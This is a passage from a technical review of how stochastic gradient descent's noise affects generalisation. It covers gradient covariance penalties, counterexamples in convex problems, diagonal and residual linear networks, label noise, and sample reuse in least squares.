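A shorter calculation connects gradient covariance to the gap without the bootstrap. Roberts (2018), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, considers one full-batch step from weights chosen independently of the data. To first order in η, the step lowers the loss on any set of examples by η times the dot product of that set's gradient with the training gradient. For a separate test set the two gradients are independent, so the average reduction is η‖∇L‖², where L is the population loss. For the training set the gradient is multiplied by itself, which adds η tr Σ/N. The gap therefore grows on average by

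η tr Σ / N

With η = 0.1, tr Σ = 100 and N = 50,000, the gap grows by 0.0002 per step. Roberts's general formula gives the same growth for a minibatch of any size, so SGD does not widen the gap any less per step than full-batch gradient descent does.

The difference between the algorithms appears after two steps. Roberts compares two full-batch steps with two SGD steps that each use half of the data. On average, the SGD steps match full-batch steps on a loss with an added penalty of η tr Σ/(4N), which is a quarter of the growth in the gap. For large N, this penalty agrees with the formula of Smith and colleagues at a batch size of N/2. SGD therefore penalises a quantity proportional to the rate at which a gradient step widens the gap.

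Roberts reports no experiments, and the calculation depends on weights that are independent of the data. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"*, a commentary that rederives the result, stresses that the argument fails once training reuses examples, because the training and test gradients no longer have the same distribution. Roberts gives a correction for this. If G_train and G_test are the mean gradients on the two sets, the gap grows by

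η tr Σ_train / N + η G_train · (G_train − G_test)

(Roberts prints the last difference with the opposite sign, which conflicts with the paper's own expression for the gap.) Suppose G_train has length 1 and G_test points the same way but is 10% shorter. The extra term is then 0.1η, fifty times the covariance term of 0.002η from the earlier numbers. A small difference between training and test gradients can therefore matter much more than the quantity that SGD penalises. Roberts introduces the term to describe overfitting, but the algebra is the same when the training points come from a different density than the test points.

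### Experiments on the bootstrap argument

Lan and colleagues tested the argument on a two-dimensional problem whose population consists of 30 known functions. Every function has a minimum at (7, 7) and a second critical point, usually also a minimum, at one of eight other places. They built ten training sets, each by drawing 30 functions with replacement and averaging them. Each draw leaves out about 11 of the 30 functions on average and repeats others, which can create deep minima that the population lacks. They ran each algorithm for 200 steps from 100 starting points.

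The mean test loss was 13.99 for gradient descent, 11.09 for gradient descent with added random noise that did not depend on the data, and 5.33 for SGD, each with an uncertainty of about 1.7. In the training set that Lan and colleagues show in detail, the misleading minimum at (7, 1) is deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7) and has smaller gradients around it. SGD still ended at (7, 7), where the gradients of the functions vary less, so neither low training loss nor flatness explains this result.

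The design favours the argument, though, because all 30 functions share the minimum at (7, 7) while their other critical points are scattered, so gradients are bound to agree near the good solution. The experiment shows that SGD can follow agreement between examples when agreement marks the better solution, and that noise without this structure helps much less. It doesn't show how often this condition holds in real data. SGD also failed from some starting points. Lan and colleagues picked one of these and found that a penalty on the part of the bound that SGD does not control led to a good solution.

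Lan and colleagues then added two explicit penalties to SGD in larger models. One, for the part that SGD already controls, was the average squared distance between single-example gradients and the full gradient. The other, for the remaining part, was the squared distance between the current minibatch gradient and the full gradient. The first model predicts ⟨a ⊙ b, x⟩, where ⊙ multiplies two weight vectors entry by entry. They trained it on 40 noisy examples with 100 input coordinates, only five of which affected the label. Most penalised runs had a lower test loss than plain SGD from the same starting point. With half as much weight on the single-example penalty as on the minibatch penalty, the best test loss was 14% lower than with the single-example penalty alone.

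This is weaker evidence for the two-part bound than it appears. Averaged over random minibatches, the minibatch penalty equals the single-example penalty divided by the batch size. Their average gradients therefore point in the same direction, and the minibatch version is a noisier estimate tied to the step SGD is taking. The 14% gain compares each penalty at its best strength, so applying the same penalty more strongly does not explain it. But the experiment does not isolate the part of the bound that the second penalty was meant to represent.

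The other model was a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, trained for 400 epochs, with well-tuned weight decay as the comparison. To save computation, Lan and colleagues used only the minibatch penalty and dropped the full gradient from it, which left the squared norm of the minibatch gradient, the same penalty that Smith and colleagues had added. Small strengths consistently reduced test loss. Larger strengths did better at small learning rates but could do harm at large ones. Training with the penalty took about 2.2 times as long. The gain confirms that this penalty can help, but it doesn't distinguish the bootstrap explanation from others.

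### Convex problems that no fixed penalty explains

The other objection is that SGD's success may not depend on any preference among solutions. In the convex problems of Dauber and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, SGD returns the average of its weights over a single pass.

Their simplest construction has two weights and a ray of perfect solutions, the points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0. Let (a, b) be the offset of the current weights from a point on the ray. If the loss is half the smallest value of a² + b² over the ray, gradient descent from zero goes straight to the nearest solution, (0, 1). If the expression is a² + ab + b² instead, the mixed term gives the early gradients a horizontal component, so the first weight grows while the second rises towards 1. Once the point on the ray that minimises this expression has α > 0, the gradient becomes vertical and the first weight stops changing.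 With very small steps, training ends at about (0.19, 1).

Both end points have zero loss under both expressions, so a penalty that clearly favours one point on the ray cannot account for both outcomes. Dauber and colleagues extend the construction to rule out essentially every penalty chosen without knowledge of the problem. Each problem here has only one loss function, so its examples do not differ and the gradient covariance is zero everywhere.

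A second construction also allows the penalty to depend on the data distribution, though not on the particular sample. Each example affects its own few weights and pushes them in one of two directions, chosen by a coin toss. Both directions lead into a flat region with the same loss, so the final weights record the coin tosses. This produces the very large set of solutions with equal training loss and equal penalty described in the first section. The construction needs a number of weights at least proportional to the number of examples. With far fewer weights, keeping them within a ball is enough to guarantee a small generalisation gap.

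These results weaken the inference from a preference to low test error, because SGD does well in these problems and no preference of the permitted kind explains why. They don't weaken the link between insensitivity and a small gap, since Dauber and colleagues note that their examples are stable. They also don't show that a penalty on gradient variability is useless where it operates. The losses in the coin-toss problem can be piecewise linear, so gradients are constant within each piece and the covariance penalty has no effect there. SGD can therefore generalise without the penalty, though the penalty could still be important in deep networks.

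Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, argue that the 2020 result has two weaknesses. When every example's loss is convex, minimising the training loss plus a suitable squared-norm penalty already achieves the best possible rate, even if its solution differs from SGD's. The two solutions might also be so close that SGD approximately minimises a penalised loss. The paper therefore assumes only that the population loss is convex, which is enough for SGD's guarantee. It proves that for any penalty fixed before the data arrive, there is a problem on which one pass of SGD over n examples comes within about 1/√n of the best population loss, while minimising the penalised training loss stays a constant distance above it however large n is.

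In Kale and colleagues' example, each data point has a random pattern of zeros and ones over d coordinates and a sign, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The loss is the sign times the distance between the weights and a target, counting only the coordinates where the pattern is one. On average this is a positive multiple of a distance to the target, so SGD moves towards the target. But if d exceeds 2ⁿ, then with probability at least about 63%, some coordinate is one in every training example with a negative sign and zero in all the others. Moving the weights along that coordinate keeps lowering the training loss but raises the population loss. A squared-norm penalty strong enough to prevent this also pulls the weights away from the target. Tuning its strength to the sample doesn't help, and Kale and colleagues extend the argument to every other penalty fixed in advance.

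This result counts more strongly against the same inference, because SGD here does not even approximately minimise a penalised training loss. Kale and colleagues concede that their theorem does not cover penalties that depend on the sample, as gradient covariance does, but they point out that such a penalty can reproduce any algorithm by having its minimum at that algorithm's output. Defending the inference therefore requires defending a specific penalty, and gradient covariance does badly in their example. Every gradient there has length one or zero. Close to the target, with small errors in many coordinates, tr Σ is close to 1, while far out along the misleading coordinate it is about 0.45, so a penalty on gradient variability would favour the wrong solution.

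The example is easier to criticise as artificial, because it has exponentially more coordinates than data points. Kale and colleagues describe a version in which the number of coordinates is proportional to n, but when it grows only as a smaller power of n, their method separates SGD from penalised minimisation by a factor of only √(log n).

They also compare SGD with gradient descent on the training loss. In one problem, no learning rate or number of steps brings gradient descent closer to the best population loss than about n^(−5/12), whereas one pass of SGD gets within about n^(−1/2). For a million examples, these gaps are roughly 0.003 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. In another problem, k passes of SGD improve the rate to 1/√(nk). Each pass reveals a part of every example that SGD had not yet seen, so repeated examples act as fresh ones.

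Kale and colleagues' closest example to deep learning is a two-layer ReLU network in which each input coordinate has its own first-layer weight. For a suitable data distribution, SGD learns it at the usual 1/√n rate, while minimising the training loss fails with probability at least 0.9. This example also needs exponentially many coordinates, and they say it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks look like their constructions.

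## How gradient noise chooses among solutions with equal loss

Kale and colleagues' problems show that SGD can do well without minimising any fixed penalty. In some small networks, though, simple arithmetic shows exactly how gradient noise moves training from one solution to another with the same loss.

Solutions can have equal loss for two reasons. The first is that a model with more weights than examples can fit a fixed dataset with many different functions, which agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. In the two-dimensional example of the first section, the weights (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) both fitted the single training example but had test errors of 0 and 1/2. The test error therefore depends on which function training reaches.

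A network with several layers can compute the same function with many different weights. If a model predicts y as abx, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) give the same prediction for every x, and so the same test error. Gradient noise can affect both the function and the weights that compute it, but only its effect on the function could explain why SGD does well on new data.

### Two weights for every coefficient

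A diagonal linear network is one of the simplest models in which gradient noise changes the learned function. Its prediction is linear, β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, but each coefficient is computed from two trained weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every weight starts at the same positive value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the weight itself. Suppose SGD draws an example on which the prediction exceeds the label by r, and the loss is a quarter of the squared error. A step with learning rate η then multiplies uᵢ by 1 − c and vᵢ by 1 + c, where c = ηrxᵢ. With very small steps these factors compound into exponentials, and the coefficients become

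βᵢ = 2α² sinh θᵢ

where the vector θ is a combination of the training inputs. The function sinh θ is close to θ when θ is small and grows exponentially when θ is large.

If α is large, a small θ is enough to fit the labels. The coefficients are then nearly proportional to θ, and training ends near the smallest-norm solution, as it does for an ordinary linear model. If α is small, θ has to be large, and the exponential makes the coefficients with the largest θᵢ much larger than the others. Training then ends near the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + … + |β_d|. Such solutions tend to be sparse, with most coefficients equal to zero.

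The single training example with input (1, 2) and label 1, also from the first section, shows the transition. Here θ must be a multiple of (1, 2), and solving for the multiple that fits the label gives these coefficients:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

The smallest-norm solution is (0.2, 0.4) and the sparse one is (0, 0.5). Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, give the general result, which comes from earlier work. Among all coefficients that fit the data, gradient flow finds those that minimise the hyperbolic entropy,

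φ_α(β) = ¼ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴)]

which behaves like the ℓ1 norm for small α and like the squared Euclidean norm for large α.

### How minibatch noise shrinks the starting scale

The product uᵢvᵢ starts at α² and stays constant under gradient flow. An SGD step multiplies it by (1 − c)(1 + c) = 1 − c², so the product shrinks unless the step is very large. Barrett and Dherin found the same factor in their two-weight model. By the end of training the product is smaller than α², and SGD reaches roughly the solution that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller initialisation.

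Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks the product, but less, because for each coefficient the square of the full gradient is smaller than the average squared gradient of single examples. The difference between these two quantities is that coefficient's contribution to tr Σ.

Pesme and colleagues turn this into a formula by modelling SGD as gradient flow with continuous random noise. The noise has the strength and structure of real minibatch noise, up to small corrections. They prove that if the learning rate is small enough, this process converges with high probability to a perfect fit, and that the fit minimises the hyperbolic entropy with α replaced, for coefficient i, by

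α∞,ᵢ = α · exp(−2η · mᵢ · ∫ L dt)

Here mᵢ is the average of xᵢ² over the training set. The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run, counting each step as time η. The formula agrees with the factor 1 − c² because the average of c² is about η²mᵢ times the average squared error, and the average squared error is 4L.

With η = 0.1, mᵢ = 1 and an accumulated loss of 10, the exponential is e⁻², about 0.135, so a starting value of α = 0.1 acts like one of 0.0135. If another input coordinate has mᵢ = 2, its exponential is e⁻⁴ and its effective starting value is about 0.0018.

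The training inputs therefore affect the bias through mᵢ. When the starting scales are small and differ between coefficients, the entropy behaves like a weighted ℓ1 norm in which |βᵢ| has weight ln(1/αᵢ). In this example the weights are 4.3 and 6.3, so the penalty is about 1.5 times as heavy on the coefficient whose input varies more. Changing the sampling density can therefore change which solution SGD is biased towards, even if the new inputs are consistent with the same set of solutions.

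A run that takes longer to fit the data accumulates more loss and ends at a sparser solution. Pesme and colleagues plotted two SGD runs that differed only in their random draws, and the one with the larger accumulated loss had the lower error on new data. They note a trade-off, because keeping the loss high for longer also takes more computation.

Their test problem had 40 examples with 100 standard normal input coordinates, five of which determined the label. SGD ended with a lower error than gradient descent at every starting scale they tried. To check the formula directly, they ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed α∞ from its recorded losses, and ran gradient descent from α∞. Gradient descent arrived at nearly the same solution as SGD.

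When α is very large, the weights barely move and the model behaves like an ordinary linear one, so Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and gradient flow to reach the same solution. SGD's bias towards sparse solutions also helps only if the true coefficients are sparse. In the example with input (1, 2), suppose the true coefficients are (0.2, 0.4) and the test inputs are standard normal. The sparse solution (0, 0.5) then has a test error of 0.05, and the smallest-norm solution has none. If the true coefficients are (0, 0.5), the errors are swapped.

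*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that for deep diagonal networks, and for two-layer ones in general, gradient flow from a vanishing initialisation minimises a modified ℓ1 norm, not necessarily the ordinary one.

### Large steps help SGD and can hurt gradient descent

Continuous noise only approximates SGD's discrete steps. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) analyse the discrete steps directly in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. They show that for any sequence of learning rates, if training converges to a perfect fit, that fit minimises the hyperbolic entropy for an effective start given by the product of all the factors 1 − c², apart from a small correction to the starting point. They also prove that training converges at learning rates of practical size.

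In their experiment, with 20 examples, 30 input coordinates and three nonzero coefficients, larger learning rates improved SGD's test loss and worsened that of full-batch gradient descent. Gradient descent got worse even though its steps also shrink the starting scale, and a calculation for the first step suggests why. Suppose the three nonzero coefficients all equal 1 and the inputs are standard normal. The square of a single-example gradient averages 5 for the three nonzero coefficients and 3 for the others. For the full gradient over 20 examples, the averages are 1.2 and 0.15, a much larger ratio.

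SGD therefore shrinks the starting scale fairly evenly across coefficients. Under gradient descent, the exponent of the shrinkage is eight times as large for the coefficients the solution needs as for the others, so the weighted ℓ1 norm penalises the needed coefficients more heavily. Even and colleagues found both effects strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverges.

### Noise on the labels and noise in every direction

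Minibatch noise vanishes when a model perfectly fits a fixed dataset, so training that starts at a bad perfect fit stays there. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied noise that doesn't vanish. At each step, they add +δ or −δ at random to the label of the example drawn. The dataset stays fixed, but the perturbation is redrawn every time, so the model can't fit it.

Their model represents each coefficient as a squared weight vᵢ². In the truth, r coefficients equal 1 and the rest equal 0. They prove that SGD with label noise and a falling learning rate recovers the true coefficients to any chosen accuracy, with probability at least 0.9, from about r² examples. The starting weights can be arbitrarily large. Without noise, gradient flow from a large start would stay close to where it began and generalise badly.

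Label noise again acts by multiplication, changing each weight by an amount proportional to the weight. A weight of 1 that goes up by 10% and then down by 10% ends at 0.99, whereas one that goes up by 0.1 and then down by 0.1 returns to exactly 1. Over many steps, the proportional noise pulls weights towards zero, and fitting the data preserves only the weights needed to match the labels.

Spherical Gaussian noise is additive, with the same strength in every direction and at every point. HaoChen and colleagues prove that gradient descent with this noise has no long-run distribution at any noise strength when all the true coefficients are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as coefficients. With so few examples, the weights can grow without limit in some directions while the training loss stays at zero, so the distribution's total probability would be infinite. The weights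 diverged in their synthetic experiment.

The same contrast appeared in a real network. HaoChen and colleagues trained VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which have little minibatch noise. Adding label noise improved the validation error by about 15% and matched small-batch training. Spherical noise at its best strength improved it by about 2%. This fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that simple noise added to the full gradient was a poor substitute for minibatches.

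The theorem's conditions are far from practice, however. It requires the noise δ to be at least about τ²d², where τ is the size of the starting weights and d is the number of coefficients. For τ = 1 and d = 100, δ must be at least around 10,000, while the labels are no larger than a few units.

Pesme and colleagues obtain a similar effect in their formula, where label noise adds δ² to the loss inside the integral and so makes the effective start smaller. They warn that too much label noise slows training or stops it from converging. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) shows that training with the continuous-time version of label noise solves a Lasso problem, which is least squares with an explicit ℓ1 penalty. It also gives conditions under which training identifies the right set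 of nonzero coefficients.

### Fresh samples leave only one function to find

All of these results about functions concern a fixed dataset. With fresh sampling, if the inputs vary in every direction, only one linear function minimises the population loss, so noise cannot steer training towards another function with equally low loss.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) study this case when the number of coefficients d is large, in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. They derive equations that track SGD at a fixed learning rate and grow more accurate as d increases. For a particular starting point and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the population loss in their continuous model falls to zero exponentially fast, so the model converges to the true function.

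García Malaxechebarría and colleagues also show a limit of the continuous noise approximation in Pesme and colleagues' analysis. The approximation is accurate when the learning rate is tiny, but in simulations it tracked SGD less well as the learning rate grew, while the high-dimensional equations stayed close. This comparison concerns the loss curve during training, and they leave implicit bias for later work. Even and colleagues' discrete result doesn't depend on the approximation.

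*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* studies fully connected linear networks, again with fresh samples. The network learns a target matrix, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along different directions. When the initial weights are small, the network learns the largest singular value first. Training then pauses near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero, before the network learns the next singular value.

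Minibatch noise left this order unchanged in the experiments and mainly made each stage slower. The noise along a direction peaks before the network has fully learned that direction. In a two-layer network without label noise, the peak comes when the learned value is half its target. In the analysis, every learned value settles exactly on its target, as under gradient flow, unless label noise keeps it fluctuating around that target.

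These conclusions rely on the assumptions that adjacent layers stay balanced in size and that the learned directions stay aligned with the target's. The alignment assumption does not always hold in the experiments, but the qualitative pattern remains. The continuous model also predicts timing poorly, because real SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every direction and the simulated equation took about 30.

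### Many ways to compute the identity

If fresh samples determine the function, noise can still decide which weights compute it. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, isolate this choice with a task in which the function is trivial. Their network has two linear layers with residual connections, which means that each layer adds its output to its input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

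The inputs are standard normal, and each label is the input plus random noise. Every step uses a new minibatch. The best possible function is the identity, f(x) = x, which the network computes whenever I + W₂ is the inverse of I + W₁, for example when both weight matrices are zero. All of these solutions have the same population loss.

In one dimension, the two layers multiply the input by numbers a and b, and the solutions are the points on the curve ab = 1. On this curve the prediction error for each example is just its label noise ε, so the gradients are −2εbx for a and −2εax for b. If ε and x both have variance 1, the expected squared gradient is 4(a² + b²). Writing w for a, so that b = 1/w, this is

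4(w² + 1/w²)

This quantity is 17 at w = 2 and reaches its minimum of 8 at w = 1 and w = −1. The population gradient vanishes on the curve, so the hidden penalty derived earlier is η/(4B) times its value. With Arditi and colleagues' settings, a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step, the penalty is 0.0425 at w = 2 and 0.02 at w = 1.

That difference is tiny compared with the loss, which can't fall below 1 because of the label noise, but it determines where SGD settles because the loss is constant along the curve. In the experiments, SGD dropped quickly onto the curve, then drifted slowly along it and settled at w = 1 or w = −1, depending on the starting point. Gradient flow on the population loss would have stopped where it first met the curve.

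The drift is compatible with Beneventano's result, covered earlier, that independent minibatches add no covariance penalty to SGD's average path. That result keeps only terms up to η², and the drift arises when later steps act on the scatter that noise has produced. Suppose the weights (a, b) are at (2, 0.5). In one step, label noise moves a by cb and b by ca, where c = 2ηεx is as likely to be positive as negative. With c = 0.1, an exaggerated value, the weights move to (2.05, 0.7), and with c = −0.1 they move to (1.95, 0.3). The average of these two points is still (2, 0.5).

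Both points are off the curve, however, and the following steps pull the weights back to it. Gradient flow preserves a² − b², which was multiplied by 1 − c² in both cases, falling from 3.75 to 3.7125. From either point, the weights therefore return to the curve at about (1.991, 0.502), slightly closer to (1, 1) than before. At η = 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 1,700 steps.

The same factor produced the sparse solutions in diagonal networks. There the training data were fixed and the model fitted them perfectly, so c went to zero and a² − b² stopped shrinking before it reached zero. With fresh noisy labels, c never goes to zero, so a² − b² shrinks all the way to zero.

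### Noise that differs between directions

With matrices in place of numbers, the expected squared gradient depends on the singular values of the first layer, I + W₁. If one of them is s and the label noise along the corresponding direction has variance λ, that direction contributes an amount proportional to

s² + λ/s²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is smallest when s⁴ = λ. The second layer undoes the first, so its singular value is 1/s. If one direction has sixteen times the noise variance of another, its singular value should therefore be twice as large in the first layer and half as large in the second. The second layer then passes less of the noise in that direction back to the first layer's gradient.

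If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), every singular value should be 1. The first layer is then orthogonal, meaning it only rotates or reflects its input. The penalty is the same for every rotation, so it does not favour the solution with zero weights.

Arditi and colleagues tested this in 16 dimensions, with 16 random seeds and 2 million steps per run. The learned first layers were close to orthogonal and generally far from the identity. Weight decay on W₁ and W₂ then brought them close to the identity. With unequal noise, the singular values averaged over five runs followed the fourth-root rule closely. Weight decay moved them towards 1, but the theory implies that no finite amount makes them all 1.

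Another test used nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with the largest noise variance 100 times the smallest. The matrix (I + W₁)ᵀ(I + W₁), averaged over the last quarter of training, differed from its predicted value by a relative error of 0.5% to 4.8%. A network with zero weights would have been off by 58.5%. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally brought the result closer to the prediction.

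In networks with more than two layers, the theory predicts that only the first and last layers depend on how the noise differs between directions, and that each middle layer stretches all directions equally. Results from training networks with three, four and five layers matched this prediction.

### Changing the weights without changing the functions

Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices, W = AB. This doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute, but it changes the gradients. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if A and B are both zero, every example's gradient is zero, whatever its label noise. Among the solutions that compute the identity, this is the only one where the penalty is zero.

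To test this, they started direct and factored networks from the same nonzero weight matrices and trained them for 800,000 steps. They also ran versions with a ReLU in each layer, which the theory doesn't cover. The table gives the results for isotropic noise. The middle column is the combined size of what the two layers add to their inputs, and the last column is the network's error in computing the identity. Both are relative to the size of the input.

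| Network | Size of the added outputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, linear | 0.915 | 0.0080 |
| Direct, ReLU | 0.868 | 0.0087 |
| Factored, linear | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Factored, ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0022 |

The factored networks' weights shrank almost to zero without weight decay, but the direct networks' weights did not. The errors also differed, although all these networks were approaching the same function. At a fixed learning rate, noise keeps the weights moving around a solution, and it disturbs them less where the gradients are small. The effect on test error is negligible here because an error of 0.008 adds about 0.006% to the population loss, nearly all of which is label noise.

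The theory identifies the solutions with the smallest penalty, but Arditi and colleagues state that it does not prove that SGD converges to them. The one-dimensional argument about a² − b² comes close to such a proof, but the matrix results rest on experiments. One two-dimensional experiment contradicts the theory. In it, the inputs and the label noise had unequal variances along different axes. The learned matrix agreed well with the prediction when the two sets of axes lined up, but not when they were at 45 degrees to each other. The discrepancy grew as the variances became more unequal. It remained at smaller learning rates, which suggests that step size was not the cause.

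## Fresh and reused samples in models that can be solved mathematically

Whether SGD does better with new examples or reused ones depends on what the comparison holds equal. In a million steps with one example per step, SGD could see a million different examples once each or make ten passes over 100,000. The single pass then uses ten times as many distinct examples in the same number of steps. If only 100,000 examples exist, the useful comparison is between one pass over them and ten, which use the same examples but take different numbers of steps. Mathematicians have worked out both comparisons for least squares and for small networks that must find a few important input directions among many.

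### SGD's average path in least squares

In least squares, the loss on each example is quadratic in the weights, so its gradient is linear in them. The average gradient over several weight vectors therefore equals the gradient at their average. If SGD draws its examples independently from a fixed dataset, its weights, averaged over runs, follow full-batch gradient descent, and individual runs scatter around that path.

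When the population loss is convex, random scatter of SGD's weights around the gradient descent path cannot lower the average loss. Suppose the population loss is w² and gradient descent has reached w = 0.5, while SGD is equally likely to be at 0.4 or 0.6. The SGD runs have losses of 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26, while gradient descent has a loss of 0.25. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, prove the general result for a continuous-time model of SGD, whose average path is gradient flow. It holds even when the test inputs come from a different density than the training inputs, provided the test loss is convex in the weights.

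The argument does not apply to the diagonal networks of the previous section, where the loss is not convex in the weights and noise can help. With shuffling, the argument holds only approximately, because shuffling adds the covariance penalty derived earlier to SGD's average path.

Paquette and colleagues also calculate how much the noise raises the loss. They study SGD with one example per step in the limit of many weights and many examples, where all runs have nearly the same loss curve. The population loss at any time is the loss on the gradient-flow path plus the remaining effect of earlier noise. Each step adds noise in proportion to the squared learning rate and the current training loss, and later steps gradually remove it.

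The extra loss disappears in the long run if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough, or if the model fits every training example. Otherwise, when the remaining training loss is small, the extra loss is roughly proportional to that training loss times the learning rate. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the extra loss is often orders of magnitude smaller than other sources of error. SGD therefore has no regularising effect here, but its noise usually adds little loss.

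SGD's main advantage in this setting is speed. Suppose the loss is a sum over examples whose inputs all have length 1, and let λ_max and λ_min be its largest and smallest nonzero curvatures. SGD needs about 1/√(λ_max λ_min) times as many epochs as well-tuned full-batch gradient descent with momentum. If the curvatures are 400 and 0.01, the factor is 0.5 and SGD is twice as fast. If they are 4 and 0.01, SGD takes five times as long. The image datasets that Paquette and colleagues examined tended to favour SGD because they have a few very large curvatures. An experiment that stops after a fixed number of epochs may therefore find a lower test error for SGD only because gradient descent has not finished. Geiping and colleagues similarly found that slow training explained most of why full-batch training did worse than SGD.

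### Late overfitting needs a fixed dataset

SGD with fresh samples follows gradient flow on the population loss on average, whereas SGD on a fixed dataset moves towards the minimum of the training loss. Noise in the dataset's labels shifts that minimum away from the minimum of the population loss.

Suppose the true value of one weight is 1, label noise has moved the training minimum to 1.5, and training starts from 0. On a fixed dataset, the weight rises from 0 through 1 to 1.5, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs to 0.25. With fresh samples, the average path rises to 1 and stays there. Overfitting on a fixed dataset tends to come late because training is slowest in directions where the inputs vary little, and label noise also moves the minimum furthest in those directions.

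With a constant learning rate η, training on fresh samples still leaves the population loss above its minimum, because each new label adds noise. For inputs of squared length about 1 and no weight decay, the equations give a final population loss equal to the minimum divided by 1 − η/2, or about 5% above the minimum at η = 0.1.

Paquette and colleagues use these equations to write an exact expression for the bootstrap error, the difference in test error between training on a fixed dataset and training on fresh samples for the same number of steps. One part is the difference between the two noise-free paths, and the other is the difference between the two contributions of SGD noise. The expression also gives the step at which the two test-error curves should separate.

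In simulations with 2,000 weights and normally distributed inputs, larger datasets gave a lower population loss after a given number of steps, with fresh sampling as the limiting case. The population loss fell and then rose only in runs on fixed datasets. A regression on a million images of cars and planes, with 6,000 random features, showed broadly the same ordering. Paquette and colleagues prove that the fixed-dataset equations approach the fresh-sampling ones as the dataset grows, but only over a fixed number of steps. They expect the agreement to break down by N steps, where N is the number of examples in the dataset, because N independent draws include only about 63% of the examples.

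### Matching the number of passes to the data

At equal numbers of distinct examples, the question is whether extra passes over them help. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, answer it for least squares with very many input directions, ordered from the most variable to the least. Two exponents describe the problem:

- The inputs have variance i^(−a) along the i-th direction. A larger a concentrates the inputs in fewer directions.
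- The i-th direction contributes i^(−b), on average, to the variance of the correct output. A larger b makes the output depend more heavily on the leading directions.

Both exponents are greater than 1. When a is larger than b, the true weights are larger in directions where the inputs vary less, and gradient descent learns these directions slowly. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the hundredth direction has an input variance of 0.0001 but contributes 0.001 to the output variance.

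The model takes M random combinations of the inputs, and SGD trains one weight for each. Lin and colleagues split its test error, excluding irreducible label noise, into four parts. The approximation error comes from having only M weights and is proportional to M^(1−b). The bias comes from directions that training has not yet learned. The variance comes from fitting noise in the labels of a finite dataset. The fluctuation error is the extra loss from SGD's scatter around gradient descent, and by the convexity argument it is never negative.

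A short calculation gives the rates for bias and variance. Gradient descent shrinks the error along direction i by a factor of about 1 − ηi^(−a) per step, so after L steps with a constant learning rate it has learned roughly the first k = L^(1/a) directions. The unlearned directions contribute i^(−b) each, which adds up to about k^(1−b). Each learned direction adds about 1/N of variance, or k/N in total. One pass has L = N, so with enough weights its error is governed by

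N^((1−b)/a)

More steps reduce the bias but increase the variance. They balance when k = N^(1/b), which takes N^(a/b) steps, or N^(a/b−1) passes. The error is then governed by

N^((1−b)/b)

which falls faster with N whenever a > b. Lin and colleagues prove these rates up to constants and logarithmic factors, with the fluctuation error no larger than the other parts up to that number of passes.

For a = 2, b = 1.5 and N = 1,000,000, one pass gives an error of N^(−1/4), about 0.032. About 100 passes give N^(−1/3), which is 0.01. Each error in the table is the sum of bias and variance, with all constants and logarithms set to 1. The last column is the same sum for a run that takes as many steps but never repeats an example, so its variance is k/L instead of k/N.

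| Passes | Steps | Directions learned | Bias | Variance | Sum | Sum with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 10⁷ | 3,162 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 31,623 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

Read down, the table compares runs on the same million examples. Ten or a hundred passes do better than one, and a thousand do worse than one. Read across, it compares equal numbers of steps, and fresh samples are never worse than reused ones. At 100 passes, reuse is worse by a factor of about two, a gap that doesn't appear in the rates because they ignore constants. At 1,000 passes, it is worse by a factor of more than six.

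The gain also depends on the size of the model. With only 1,000 weights, the approximation error alone is about 0.032, so extra passes could not bring the total error down to 0.01.

If a is smaller than b, reusing samples does not improve the rate. For a = 1.5 and b = 2, the best number of directions to learn from a million examples is 1,000, and one pass is more than enough to learn them. The learning rate then has to be smaller so that SGD learns fewer directions and scatters less.

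Lin and colleagues also compare runs with equal computing budgets, measured as the number of steps times the number of weights. At equal budgets, fresh and reused samples reach the same best rate, so reuse saves no computation, but it does reduce the amount of data needed. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, reuse needs only 10⁶ distinct examples for 10⁸ steps.

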